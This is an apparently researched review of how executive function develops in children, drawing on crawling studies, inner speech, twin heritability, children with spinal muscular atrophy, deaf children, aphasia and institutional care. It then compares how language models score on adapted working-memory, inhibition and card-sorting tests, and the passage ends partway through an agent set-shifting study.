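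But infants who crawled on their bellies did no better than infants who couldn't crawl, no matter how many weeks they had been crawling. Kermoian and Campos thought belly crawling took so much effort that these infants had no attention to spare for their surroundings. That is plausible, but belly crawlers might also just be less mature than infants who crawl on their hands and knees. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* describes a similar study of 7½-month-olds, in which infants with less than four weeks' experience of moving around had no advantage either.

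Unpublished research from Beijing helps to separate the effects of experience from those of age. The infants began to move on their own two to four months later than is typical in North America. They did badly on the A-not-B task at first, then improved dramatically as they gained experience of moving, regardless of when they had started.

It is less clear that learning to crawl improves executive function. In an experiment by Bai and Bertenthal, infants about 33 weeks old watched a toy disappear under one of two cups, and then the experimenters moved the infants to the other side of the table. Hands-and-knees crawlers found the toy 72% of the time, compared with 30% for belly crawlers and 25% for infants who couldn't crawl. But when the experimenters turned the table instead, which changes the cups' positions relative to the infant in the same way, the groups did equally well. If the hands-and-knees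 crawlers had become better at holding back a mistaken reach, they should have had an advantage in both cases. They seem to have learned something more specific about how the positions of objects change when you move.

*The role of locomotion in psychological development* acknowledges that none of these studies shows that crawling causes infants to search better. Researchers had already shown that moving around on their own changes how infants respond to heights. They randomly assigned some infants who couldn't yet crawl to practise driving a small motorized cart by pulling a joystick. When an experimenter later lowered the infants over a drop, those who had driven showed a stronger heart response than those who had not. At the time of the review, researchers were using the same cart to test whether driving also improves search.

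In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reported the best-known experiment on self-produced movement, using ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit cylinder with striped walls. One kitten, harnessed to one end of a pivoting bar, could walk in circles. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end and moved only when the first kitten did. Both saw nearly the same things, but only the walking kitten could connect what it saw with its own steps.

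The walking kittens later put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided a steep drop. The passengers did not, but they recovered after two days of moving around freely in a lit room.

Held and Hein's experiment is strong evidence that interactive experience can teach an animal something it would not learn from being carried past the same sights. But the walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight, and Held and Hein did not test whether the carried kittens could hold back a tempting response or remember where food was. Using the experiment to argue about executive function therefore goes well beyond what it tested.

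The results with the cart and the baby-walker also suggest that interaction is the part of embodied experience that matters. Pulling a joystick requires very little from the body, but it lets infants control where they go and see the result immediately. Software can have interactive experience too.

### Speech turned inward

Young children often talk to themselves while doing something difficult. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought this was the beginning of self-control. At first an adult tells the child what to do, then the child says it aloud to itself, and eventually the speech becomes silent. In one of Vygotsky's examples, a five-year-old was drawing a tram when the pencil broke. The child muttered "It's broken", picked up some paints and drew a tram that had been broken in an accident. The remark seems to have helped the child find a new plan.

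Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria tested this by asking children to squeeze a rubber bulb when they saw one light and do nothing when they saw another. He reported that three-year-olds who told themselves not to squeeze tended to squeeze anyway, as if speaking set off the movement, and that by about five, children acted on the meaning of the words. Miller, Shelton and Flavell repeated the work in 1970 and did not find the stages Luria had described.

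Experiments on adults support the more general idea that inner speech helps people control what they do. In 2003, Emerson and Miyake asked people to alternate between adding and subtracting, much as in Miyake's earlier test of shifting, while saying "a-b-c" over and over. Saying the letters slowed their switching more than tapping a foot did, particularly when the page did not show which operation came next. Adults apparently use inner speech to remind themselves what to do, but the experiment doesn't show that children need it to develop control.

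Scionti and colleagues compared how early language and movement related to executive function in 110 Italian preschoolers. Children whose parents reported better early language, especially grammar, had better working memory and cognitive flexibility. Some gross motor skills before the age of three predicted inhibition. Movement and language might therefore support different parts of executive function, but parents had to recall what their children could do years earlier, and the researchers chose about half the children because their parents had reported slow development.

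If much of self-control is inner speech, or telling yourself what to do next, the lack of a body seems less important, because a system that produces text already works in words. Okcu and colleagues' model, which chose better moves when it reasoned in words first, somewhat resembles a child muttering over a drawing. But the child's words had a purpose from the start, because the child wanted to finish the drawing and could see that the pencil no longer worked.

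### Learning control from other people

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies children and apes, thinks other people matter more to the development of executive function than crawling or words do. In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), he argues that infants younger than nine months decide only whether or not to do something. This is enough to find a toy under a single cloth. The A-not-B task uses two cloths, and to choose between them the infant must consider both options before acting. Tomasello thinks this becomes possible at 9 to 12 months, when infants begin to imagine actions and their likely results.

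The next big change comes at age three or four, when children start to check and revise their own thinking. Tomasello proposes that much of human cognitive flexibility comes from doing things with others. Suppose two children are carrying a table through a doorway with a step, and only the child walking forwards can see the step. To get through, each has to take into account what the other can see and change course when the other disagrees. Tomasello suggests that children gradually learn to do this alone, by looking at a problem from a second point of view.

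This idea fits the timing fairly well, since children become able to switch rules at around the age when they begin to coordinate with their peers. But Tomasello presents it as a new proposal, and the timing fits other explanations just as well. Children are also learning grammar at that age, and their frontal lobes are still maturing. A stronger test would be to give some children much more practice at coordinating and see whether they became better at switching rules when working alone.

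If Tomasello is right, children acquire executive function through interaction, much of it social. A child playing with others constantly meets people who want something different and react when they don't get it. Text contains many arguments and negotiations, but a network in pretraining can't take part in them.

### What twin studies measure

Genes seem to leave little room for any of these experiences to affect executive function. In 2008, Naomi Friedman and colleagues reported that differences between young adults in general executive function were 99% heritable. *Genes Unite Executive Functions in Childhood* (Engelhardt, 2015) estimated the figure at 100% in 505 twins and triplets aged about 8 to 15.

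Such studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version, researchers work out three quantities from the correlation between identical twins (r₁) and the correlation between fraternal twins (r₂):

- heritability = 2(r₁ − r₂)
- the effect of the environment that twins share, such as their home = 2r₂ − r₁
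- the effect of everything else, including measurement error = 1 − r₁

If identical twins' scores correlated at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, heritability would be 60%, and shared and unshared environment would account for 20% each. A heritability of 100% requires a correlation of 1 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins.

The 100% heritability estimate applies only to what all of Engelhardt's tests had in common. Individual tests gave very different results. On one that required children to hold back a response when they heard a tone, about 94% of the variation in scores came from experiences the twins didn't share or from measurement error.

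Perry, Chevalier and Luciano (2025), in *GenomicSEM Modelling of Diverse Executive Function GWAS Improves Gene Discovery*, note that full heritability seems to break a supposed law of behavioural genetics, that no trait is 100% heritable. Studies that examine DNA directly give lower figures. Donati, Dumontheil and Meaburn (2019), in *Genome-Wide Association Study of Latent Cognitive Measures in Adolescence*, found that common genetic variants explained 30% of the variation in working memory among 4,611 adolescents, but they detected no contribution to inhibition. This method misses rare variants, so it should give lower figures than twin studies, but 99% is still probably best understood as "very high".

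But even a heritability of 100% would not show that children can develop executive function without experience. Heritability measures why people in a particular group differ from one another, so it can't measure the effect of an experience they have all had. Nearly all the twins in Texas had moved around, heard people talk, played with others and gone to school. Even if one of those experiences were essential to executive function, it would add nothing to the differences between them.

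In *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared children from societies where everyone goes to school with children from rural communities without schools. They found large differences on standard tests of executive function and concluded that these tests partly measure skills specific to certain cultures. An experience such as schooling can therefore make a big difference between communities even if it makes little difference among Texan schoolchildren. The ages in the usual timetable come almost entirely from schooled societies, so they may not apply to children everywhere.

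Engelhardt also removed the effect of age before calculating heritability. This is appropriate when comparing twins of different ages, but it removes the improvement between 8 and 15 that a theory of learning is meant to explain. All the children could learn a great deal in those years and still keep the same ranking relative to one another.

Genes can also work through experience. A child who finds it easy to concentrate may ask for more puzzles, get more practice and improve further. An identical twin would probably do the same, so the calculation counts the benefit of the puzzles as genetic. *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses* makes a similar point about children with different genes who respond differently to the same environment, an effect that twin studies usually count as heritability too.

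*Heritability of Psychological Traits and Developmental Milestones in Infancy*, a meta-analysis, estimates that heritability is 48% for attention and 59% for movement-related abilities. The shared environment accounted for 45% of the differences in basic cognitive functions. These are not tests of executive function itself, but they suggest that homes matter more in infancy, when the foundations of executive function should form if the movement account is right.

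### What evolution may have supplied

Infants clearly don't start from nothing, although heritability can't settle whether experience is necessary. Tomasello argues that control systems built up in layers over hundreds of millions of years. In his account, the first vertebrates could pursue a goal or freeze, the first mammals could also compare options and plan, and the first great apes could also reconsider a decision. The evidence comes from experiments on living lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees, used as stand-ins for those ancestors. The details are speculative, since modern lizards have been evolving for as long as we have, but it is hard to doubt that humans inherited much of their machinery for control.

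The human genome is far too small to list the brain's 100 trillion or so connections one by one. Its roughly 3 billion letters would fit into 750 megabytes. By LeCun's more recent figure for the optic nerve, a child takes in that much through its eyes in about six minutes. The genome can lay out brain regions, determine roughly what connects to what, and set rules for how connections change with use.

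Some of those rules seem to rely on experiences that every infant normally has. Bell and Fox recorded brain activity in eight-month-olds and found that different regions were more closely coupled in infants who had been crawling for one to four weeks than in non-crawlers or experienced crawlers. They suggested that the brain produces extra connections in anticipation of crawling and prunes them afterwards. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* argues that practice is a likelier cause of the closer coupling, since infants usually try other ways of moving before they settle on hands and knees. Both explanations involve inheritance and experience.

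Evolution is also, in a sense, a way of learning from the results of actions. Animals that chased the wrong thing or failed to freeze left fewer descendants, so the outcomes of their actions shaped the brains that infants now inherit. A strong inherited component in executive function is therefore compatible with the view that control has to come from acting in the world, since the child's ancestors may have done much of the acting.

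A language model's weights usually start out random, so it inherits nothing comparable. It does learn a great deal from text written by people who had both the evolved machinery and a childhood in which to use it, and reinforcement learning then gives it practice of its own. But if evolution supplied much of the machinery for control, several years of play in a robot body would not give a network the equivalent of a human childhood, because it would lack the brain that evolved to learn from those experiences.

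## Children who could not move freely and children deprived of language

Disease, deafness and neglect sometimes deprive children of one of the experiences that usually come together in early childhood, such as moving around, learning a language or living with a family. If children who never move freely still develop normal executive function, free movement can't be essential to it. The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because whatever takes away one experience usually affects others too.

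### Toddlers who have never crawled

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles but leaves sensation normal. Doctors classify it by when it begins and how much movement the child achieves. The table shows the three main childhood types, as described in *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026). The life expectancies are for patients who don't receive the drugs introduced since 2016.

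| Type | Onset | Greatest movement achieved | Life expectancy without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before 6 months | Cannot sit unaided | Under 2 years |
| 2 | 6–18 months | Sits, but cannot stand or walk | 10–40 years |
| 3 | After 18 months | Walks with difficulty | Reaches adulthood |

Children with type 2 are especially informative because they can sit up, talk and use their hands but never learn to crawl or walk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* describes three studies of such children by James Rivière and colleagues in France. None of the children had ever crawled, walked or driven a motorized wheelchair, and the researchers compared each group with healthy children of the same age.

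In the first study, 12 children with an average age of 30 months watched an experimenter hide a toy under one of several cups on a tray, then turn the tray halfway round before letting them search. They did as well as the healthy children. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bai and Bertenthal's crawling infants also had no advantage over non-crawlers when the experimenters turned the table.

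The second study is more relevant to executive function. An experimenter moved a toy out of sight among three cloths, and children had to work out where it was. The 14 children with spinal muscular atrophy did significantly better than the 14 healthy children. Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, relate this to inhibition, since healthy toddlers tend to respond more impulsively. But they also warn that weak muscles may have affected the result. Children who find reaching tiring have a good reason to think before they reach.

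Rivière and colleagues thought the children were paying closer attention. The children were slower than the healthy children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, and weakness alone should have slowed them on both. This is a reasonable argument against a purely mechanical explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the children had learned to be careful because reaching is hard for them.

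In the third study, 12 children with the disease understood French words for spatial relations as well as healthy children did, and were better at producing them, especially "in front of" and "behind".

These toddlers had missed out on crawling and walking, but they had plenty of interactive experience. They could look around, reach for nearby things and talk, and they were skilled at getting their caregivers to do things for them. A two-year-old who asks for the ball under the sofa, gets the wrong ball and complains has chosen an action, seen the result and tried something else. The studies are therefore good evidence that toddlers can learn to search for hidden objects without moving around by themselves, but they provide little evidence about whether children could learn this without interaction.

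### Executive function in adults with the disease

Rivière's tests covered only a small part of executive function, at an age when it is still immature. In *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* (2021), Mix, Schreiber-Katz and colleagues gave a broader set of tests to German adults with spinal muscular atrophy types 2 and 3. The patients did not differ significantly from healthy adults in executive function or in any other area tested. Among the 25 patients with measures of both movement and executive function, those who could move less tended to have better executive function.

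The correlation was −0.36 using Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of patients. Ignoring ties, the patient with less movement had the better executive score in about 68% of pairs. Mix and colleagues suggest that people with severe disabilities may get more practice at solving problems, or may have spare mental resources that other people use to control their movements.

These explanations are speculative, and the correlation may be a fluke. It was the only significant one among five areas of cognition, and with a p-value of 0.018, it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five. Age at onset, which is more relevant to a theory about childhood, was not significantly related to executive function. More importantly, the adults with type 2, who had never walked, did no worse than those with type 3, with median scores of 40.5 and 38 out of 48, respectively.

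Some other studies do find deficits, including four listed in *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In two of them, adults with type 3 had worse executive function than healthy adults. In another, adults with type 2 had below-average working memory. In the fourth, a study of 57 children and adolescents, those with type 3 had worse working memory than those with type 2.

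A lack of movement doesn't explain the pattern well, because people with type 3 learned to walk and so should do better than people with type 2. A direct effect of the disease on the brain doesn't explain it well either. The protein that patients lack is thought to help the front of the brain develop, but people with type 3 usually have more of it than people with type 2. Each study had very few patients, so some of these differences are probably noise.

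### The most severe cases

Children with type 1 can move much less, and their results are worse and much less consistent. Polido and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12 children with type 1 and 12 healthy children matched pairs of items by looking at their answer for two seconds. The two groups were equally accurate at matching identical pictures, but the children with type 1 were slower and less accurate at the harder tasks, such as matching capital letters to small ones. However, children have to be taught letters, and some of the children may not have been used to the eye-tracking equipment.

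Yang and colleagues report two children with type 1 whose IQs were 40 or below. Standard IQ tests underestimate children who can barely speak or use their hands, but that probably doesn't fully explain these scores, because one of the children couldn't recognize familiar objects or remember daily routines. Brain scans of both children showed abnormalities. The disease itself, rather than the lack of movement, may therefore impair thinking in some severe cases.

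Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, found almost the opposite. They examined the records of 22 untreated Italian children with type 1, aged 3 to 11, none of whom had ever sat unsupported. The children had to choose the missing piece of a pattern from six options. An examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, with an eyebrow or eye movement if necessary. The median IQ was 120, no child scored below 100, and children who could move less did not score lower.

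The typical child with type 1 is very unlikely to have an IQ of 120. The clinic had seen 74 children with type 1, but the study included only those who were in stable health, had a reliable way of signalling yes and no, and had complete records. The study had no control group, and an examiner who knew the right answer could have given it away by accident. The test also measures reasoning rather than executive function as such. Even so, solving these puzzles requires keeping a pattern in mind while considering six options, and some of these children could do this despite being almost completely paralysed.

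Survival also affects which children researchers can study. A German study found normal or above-average intelligence in children and adolescents, but 128 of the 261 patients in its original sample had died, most of them with type 1. The survivors probably had milder disease on average, and perhaps better care. New drugs now keep many more children with severe disease alive, so studies from before and after these drugs are not really comparable.

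Biagi and colleagues tested 32 toddlers with type 1 who had received one of the new drugs. Their median cognitive score was 85, compared with 100 for children in general. Scores were not significantly related to overall movement, but they correlated at 0.65 with how well the children used their hands, and this link remained after the researchers controlled for overall movement.

This is some of the better evidence that the body matters, because it fits the idea that toddlers learn by handling things. But some items on the cognitive test require a child to reach for or handle objects, which would create a correlation even if the children's thinking were unaffected. Biagi and colleagues think this overlap is limited, since the cognitive items don't penalize slow or clumsy movements. The correlation could also arise because the disease affects both the hands and the brain more in some children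 than in others.

It seems that children don't need to crawl or walk to think well, but it is still unclear whether they need to use their hands.

### Giving toddlers a wheelchair

If moving around helps executive function, giving immobile children a way to move should improve it. Jones, McEwen and Neas (2012) randomly assigned 28 children with severe motor impairments, aged 14 to 30 months, to receive a powered wheelchair or go without one. They tested the children again a year later.

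The children with wheelchairs improved more in understanding language and in mobility, and needed less help from caregivers with moving around and looking after themselves. The researchers found no significant benefit on the cognitive part of their developmental test, and they did not test executive function separately. With only 28 children, who had various conditions, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

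Like the infants who drove carts in the experiment on heights, these toddlers could decide where to go by moving a joystick. Adults may then have talked to them about what they found, which could explain the gain in language. Many of the children in the studies above could also choose where to go, including 15 of the 22 children in Zappa and colleagues' study, who used a powered wheelchair.

### Deaf children with and without an early language

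Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language when the child is born. Many of these children can't hear speech well enough to learn it easily and have nobody to sign with, so they may spend their first years without full access to any language. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn their first language at the normal age. Comparing the two groups can help separate the effects of deafness from the effects of language deprivation.

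*Nonverbal Executive Function is Mediated by Language* (Botting, Jones and colleagues, 2016) tested 108 deaf and 125 hearing children in Britain and Ireland, whose average age was nearly nine. Only 24 of the deaf children had deaf parents. The six tests of executive function required no speech or signing. In one, the experimenter tapped a series of blocks and the child had to tap them in reverse order.

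The deaf children did worse than the hearing children on five of the six tests. After the researchers adjusted for nonverbal reasoning and processing speed, gaps remained on two tests of working memory and one of inhibition. Before adjustment, the gaps were 0.57 standard deviations on each working memory test and 0.34 on the inhibition test. Many deaf children scored as well as their hearing peers.

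Botting and colleagues then tested whether language could explain the gap. If it does, deaf and hearing children with equally large vocabularies should have equally good executive function, and the researchers found that they did. Being able to hear predicted better executive function, with a standardized coefficient of 0.19, but after the researchers controlled for vocabulary, the coefficient was −0.11 and no longer significant. When they reversed the analysis, differences in executive function did not explain the gap in vocabulary. They concluded that language supports executive function and not the other way round.

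The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Deaf children have smaller vocabularies mainly because they can't hear people talk, so we would expect a vocabulary gap even between deaf and hearing children with identical executive function. The result of the reverse analysis was therefore almost certain in advance, and it doesn't rule out that good executive function also helps children learn words. The researchers also tested each child only once. *The Directionality of the Relationship Between Executive Functions and Language Skills* describes a follow-up that also found a link between vocabulary and executive function over time, in both deaf and hearing children.

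Deaf children who sign from birth are a more direct test. *Auditory Deprivation Does Not Impair Executive Function, But Language Deprivation Might* (Hall, Eigsti and colleagues, 2017) compared 42 such children with 45 hearing children, using a questionnaire in which parents report everyday problems with self-control, planning and memory. The signing children's scores were normal for their age and similar to those of the hearing children. If deafness itself damaged executive function, the deaf children should have had more problems.

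A larger study by many of the same researchers, *Executive Function in Deaf Children*, added 26 deaf children who used speech and had cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the hearing nerve. These children had some access to sound but had lacked full access to language before getting the implants. Parents' reports suggested that early language mattered more than early sound. The children's test results showed the same pattern, but none of the differences between the groups was significant.

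Kotowicz, Woll and Herman (2023), in *Executive function in deaf native signing children*, point out weaknesses in the 2017 study. The signing children were more likely than the hearing children to have raised scores for problems with inhibition and working memory, though not high enough to be clinical. Also, nearly 80% of their deaf parents had graduated from college, which is not typical of deaf parents.

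Kotowicz and colleagues compared 20 deaf Polish children who had signed from birth with 20 hearing children, whose mothers had more education. The two groups did similarly well on working memory, switching rules, planning and ignoring misleading information. In a task where the children had to press a key for a boat but not for a fountain, deaf children aged 6 to 9 pressed at the wrong time much more often than hearing children, but deaf children aged 10 to 12 did not.

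Early signing is also associated with better results among deaf children. According to Science News' *Early exposure to signing helps deaf kids on mental task*, Hauser asked 115 deaf children to join numbered circles in order while alternating between colours. Children who began learning sign language at around three took about 17 seconds longer than those who had signed from birth. In similar tests of 40 adults, the difference was 23 seconds, so late learners don't seem to catch up. Goodwin, Carrigan and colleagues (2022), in *Language not Auditory Experience is Related to Parent-Reported Executive Functioning*, found that preschoolers with earlier access to language had fewer parent-reported problems with executive function, but earlier access to sound was not associated with fewer problems.

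Some researchers still think that hearing matters in its own right. In their view, as Kotowicz and colleagues describe it, sound arrives as a sequence, so hearing it trains the brain to handle sequences, which supports other abilities. William Kronenberger and David Pisoni's newer version of the theory also gives important roles to language and family life. The two sides now mostly disagree about whether a lack of sound does any additional harm. The good results of children who sign from birth suggest that any such harm is small.

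Deaf children of deaf parents differ from other deaf children in more than language, which weakens the case for language. Most are deaf for genetic reasons, as were 18 of the 20 in Poland, whereas other children may be deaf because of an illness or premature birth that could also have affected the brain. Deaf parents also know from experience how to get and keep a deaf toddler's attention. No one has randomly assigned deaf babies to early or late signing, and it would be unethical to do so.

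### Adults who lose language

If language improves executive function, it might do so in two ways. Children might use words to get through a task, as when they mutter instructions to themselves, or years of using language might change how their executive function develops. *Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* raises this question but can't settle it, because children with better language would score higher either way.

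People who lose language as adults can help separate these possibilities. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. In a 2024 review, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue that people with severe aphasia can still plan, do arithmetic, reason about causes and work out what other people are thinking. In one study, three men who couldn't reliably tell from a sentence who had done what to whom could still calculate, including problems with brackets. The review also cites brain scans of healthy people in which the areas that process language are largely inactive during demanding tasks that don't involve words.

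Some people with aphasia reason poorly. In 2005, Juliana Baldo and colleagues found that stroke patients with worse language also did worse on a card-sorting test that required them to discover a rule and switch when it changed. But a stroke large enough to destroy language often damages neighbouring areas too. The patients who reason well are more informative, because they show that an adult brain can control thought with very little working language.

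The evidence from aphasia doesn't show that a child could develop executive function without language, because the patients had used language for decades before their strokes. It is therefore compatible with the evidence from deaf children. Language may help people acquire executive function without being necessary to keep it.

### Children who grew up in institutions

Institutions in Romania used to raise large numbers of abandoned children with very little individual attention. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in the early 2000s, randomly assigned 136 of these children, aged 6 to 31 months at the start, to stay in institutional care or move to foster families. The researchers also followed children of similar ages who had always lived with their own families.

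Foster care improved the children's general intelligence. At four and a half, average IQs were 73 for those assigned to stay in institutions, 81 for those assigned to foster care and 109 for those who had always lived with their families.

Foster care did much less for executive function. Wade and colleagues reported in 2019 on tests at ages 8, 12 and 16. All the groups improved with age, but children who had ever lived in an institution remained behind in attention and planning, whether or not they had moved to a foster family. The gap in spatial working memory had widened by 16. Foster children eventually caught up on some tests of visual memory and learning.

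One interpretation is that executive function depends on something that happens very early. The average child was nearly two when the trial began, and by that age most infants have been practising simple forms of control for over a year. But the random assignment tests only the effect of foster care, so the gap between children from institutions and other children could partly reflect poor nutrition in the womb or whatever led their parents to give them up. Many children assigned to stay in institutions later moved to families, so the trial probably underestimates how much foster care can help.

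The trial also doesn't show which part of family life matters. Infants in these institutions spent much of the day in cots, and few adults talked to them, played with them or responded when they cried. Moving to a foster family gave them more movement, language and interaction all at once.

### What the comparisons can separate

Dye and Pascalis (2017), in *The Impact of Sensory, Linguistic and Social Deprivation on Cognition*, warn that different kinds of deprivation are not independent. A deaf child in a hearing family may learn language late, which makes it harder to join in with other people and so reduces the chances to learn language. When such a child has trouble with self-control, the cause could be a lack of words or a lack of conversation, and it is hard to tell which because a young child gets both from the same people.

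The effects of limited movement are easier to isolate than those of language deprivation, because children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy usually have normal hearing and speech and attentive families. They therefore provide better evidence that agency and executive function can develop without crawling or walking than deaf children provide that these abilities require language.

Children who lack either movement or language may also be able to make up for it with the other, as when a toddler who can't walk asks for a toy. If either is enough to give a child practice at pursuing goals, studying children who lack only one will make both look less important than they are. The children in Romanian institutions had too little of both, and they had lasting problems with executive function, but they were deprived of so much else that we can't attribute those problems to this combination.

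All of these groups had some interactive experience. Even the most severely paralysed children in Zappa and colleagues' study could raise an eyebrow and have somebody respond. All the children also had bodily needs and a human brain, so the comparisons can't show whether executive function could develop without them.

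## Language models on tests of executive function

Language models have neither human brains nor bodily needs, so their scores on psychological tests could help show whether executive function requires them. But psychologists designed the tests for people, who see things briefly, forget them and press buttons, so researchers have to change the tests before a model can take them. These changes affect what a score means.

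### Working memory with the history in view

In the 2-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and has to say whether each matches the letter two steps earlier. In the sequence G, V, G, the second G is a match. The person has to keep two letters in mind and replace one of them at every step. Text versions usually leave the earlier letters in the model's input, so the model only has to locate the right letter there, not remember it.

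Models do extremely well when a test only requires storage. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas the average person manages about seven. They were much worse at reversing lists. With 15 digits, accuracy ranged from 0% to 83% across models, though people can typically reverse only about five. On the 2-back test, the models scored between 68% and 89%, compared with about 91% for people.

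*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with published human data on 13 psychological tests. In the 2-back test, the models wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, while people did so for 7%. The nine largest models that answered without reasoning first also made this error more often than people.

Researchers have suggested that language models may do poorly on these tests for reasons unrelated to lacking a body. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suspect that the cause is self-attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight the network gives to each earlier token. Hou and colleagues cite research by Hu and Lewis suggesting that some models misunderstand the instructions.

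Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a search game instead. In the hard version, two kinds of token are hidden in 12 boxes, and the player opens one box at a time. Each token found then moves to a box that has never held one of its kind, until both kinds have been in every box. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the rate of avoidable mistakes, such as reopening a box known to be empty. A player who finds every token but makes 10 such mistakes in 100 guesses scores 0.90.

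Eleven people played with and without a record of their earlier moves. On the hard text version, the record raised their average from 0.84 to 0.97. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which always had the record, both scored 1.00.

GPT-5's score fell to 0.63 when the game used only images. It recovered to 0.99 when the researchers added written feedback, even though the feedback contained no new information about the boxes. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.87 with text to 0.005 with images. In more than half of its guesses, it named a place where there was no box. These errors were failures to read the picture, so we can learn almost nothing about its working memory from them.

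### Holding back the obvious answer

In 2024, Pengrui Han and colleagues adapted the A-not-B task for language models. They gave a model several multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, followed by one whose correct answer was B. Models such as Llama 3 8B often answered A again, much as an infant reaches for the old hiding place. Song and colleagues cite this result as evidence of weak inhibition. The result is less informative about current models, which are much more capable and usually reason before they answer. The closest evidence on newer models comes from text versions of a card-sorting test, in which GPT-5 never went back to a rule that feedback had shown to be wrong.

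The Stroop test results are more worrying. Hou and colleagues replaced coloured ink with a written colour label, and the model had to give the label and ignore the word. When the two conflicted, the models' average accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. But for the nine largest non-reasoning models, interference was only 4 percentage points greater than for people, and the uncertainty range for that difference included zero. In a go/no-go test, the same nine models never responded when they should have held back, whereas people did so 21% of the time.

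Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, kept the coloured ink and gave models images of word lists. (This is the psychologist Suketu Patel, not Sutton's interviewer.) PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* gives their results for lists in which every word conflicted with its ink:

| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
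| 5 | 91% | Performed well |
| 10 | 57% | Stable |
| 20 | — | Stable |
| 40 | 15% | 24% |

When the lists mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to nearly zero. The press release reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. People can name the ink colors accurately throughout a long list.

Trouble seeing colours probably doesn't fully explain these failures. In Dolan (2026), *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Suketu Patel says that the models were nearly perfect at naming the colour of rows of X's. They could see the ink and get through the list, but they slipped into reading when the items were words.

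This is the best evidence here of a specific weakness in inhibition, but the researchers attribute it to the network's design, which they argue has no mechanism for giving a goal priority over a well-practised response. Models also have much more practice at reading words than at naming colours, and Suketu Patel expects that more training data could let them handle longer lists. If so, models might need more pictures of coloured words rather than the kind of experience a child gets from growing up.

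### Sorting cards after the rule changes

The Wisconsin card sorting test measures how well people adapt when a rule stops working. The player matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without being told which of these counts. The rule changes once the player seems to have learned it. One run might go like this:

1. The player has matched five cards by colour, all correctly. The program now changes the rule to number without saying so.
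2. The next card shows three blue stars. The player matches it to one blue circle, because both are blue, and learns that this is wrong. There was no way to see this mistake coming.
3. The player drops colour and tries shape on the next card, which is also wrong.
4. Only number is left. The player matches two green circles to two red squares and is correct.
5. The player now has to keep matching by number, even when a card of the right colour or shape looks tempting.

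A player who returns to colour at step 3 is persisting with a rule that no longer works, which is what psychologists usually mean by inflexibility. One who abandons number at step 5 has found the rule but failed to stick with it. A player who picks cards at random may get the same score as either, so the pattern of mistakes matters more than the total.

De Langis and colleagues gave models a version with 102 cards. With instructions like those given to people, the six text-only models got between 12% and 32% right. Choosing a rule at random would give about 33%, and healthy adults get about 77%. The models had hardly learned any rule, so most of their mistakes did not come from sticking to the previous one. Spelling out a good strategy raised the best score to 52%.

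Haznitrama and colleagues found very different results in newer models. In their test, a player completes a rule by getting five cards right in a row, and scores five divided by the number of cards this took. The player in the example would score 5/7, or 0.71, for the new rule. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule and has eight rules to complete. Someone who guessed the first rule immediately and made only one mistake each time the rule changed would score 0.85.

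| Hard version | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| People, with the history visible | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.07 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as people when tested with either text or images. They cannot have needed a body to do this, although they had been trained on more than text. Grok 4.1 Fast did as well as people when tested with text but terribly with images, which again looks more like trouble with images than a lack of flexibility.

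### When a tool stops working

Cards are artificial, so Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, hid the same kind of change in an agent's work. The agent had to schedule meetings using three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group could change after 15, 40 and 65 turns, and the only sign of a change was that calls to the old tools began to fail. For comparison, some runs left out the later changes.

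Ye's main score takes the share of calls that went to the working group of tools after each change and multiplies those shares together. An agent that always calls one working tool and one broken tool completes every task but scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, after two changes. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. It scored 0.27 and completed essentially every task when the second change restored a group that had worked before. It scored 0.28 when there was no second change, so that change can't explain the low score.

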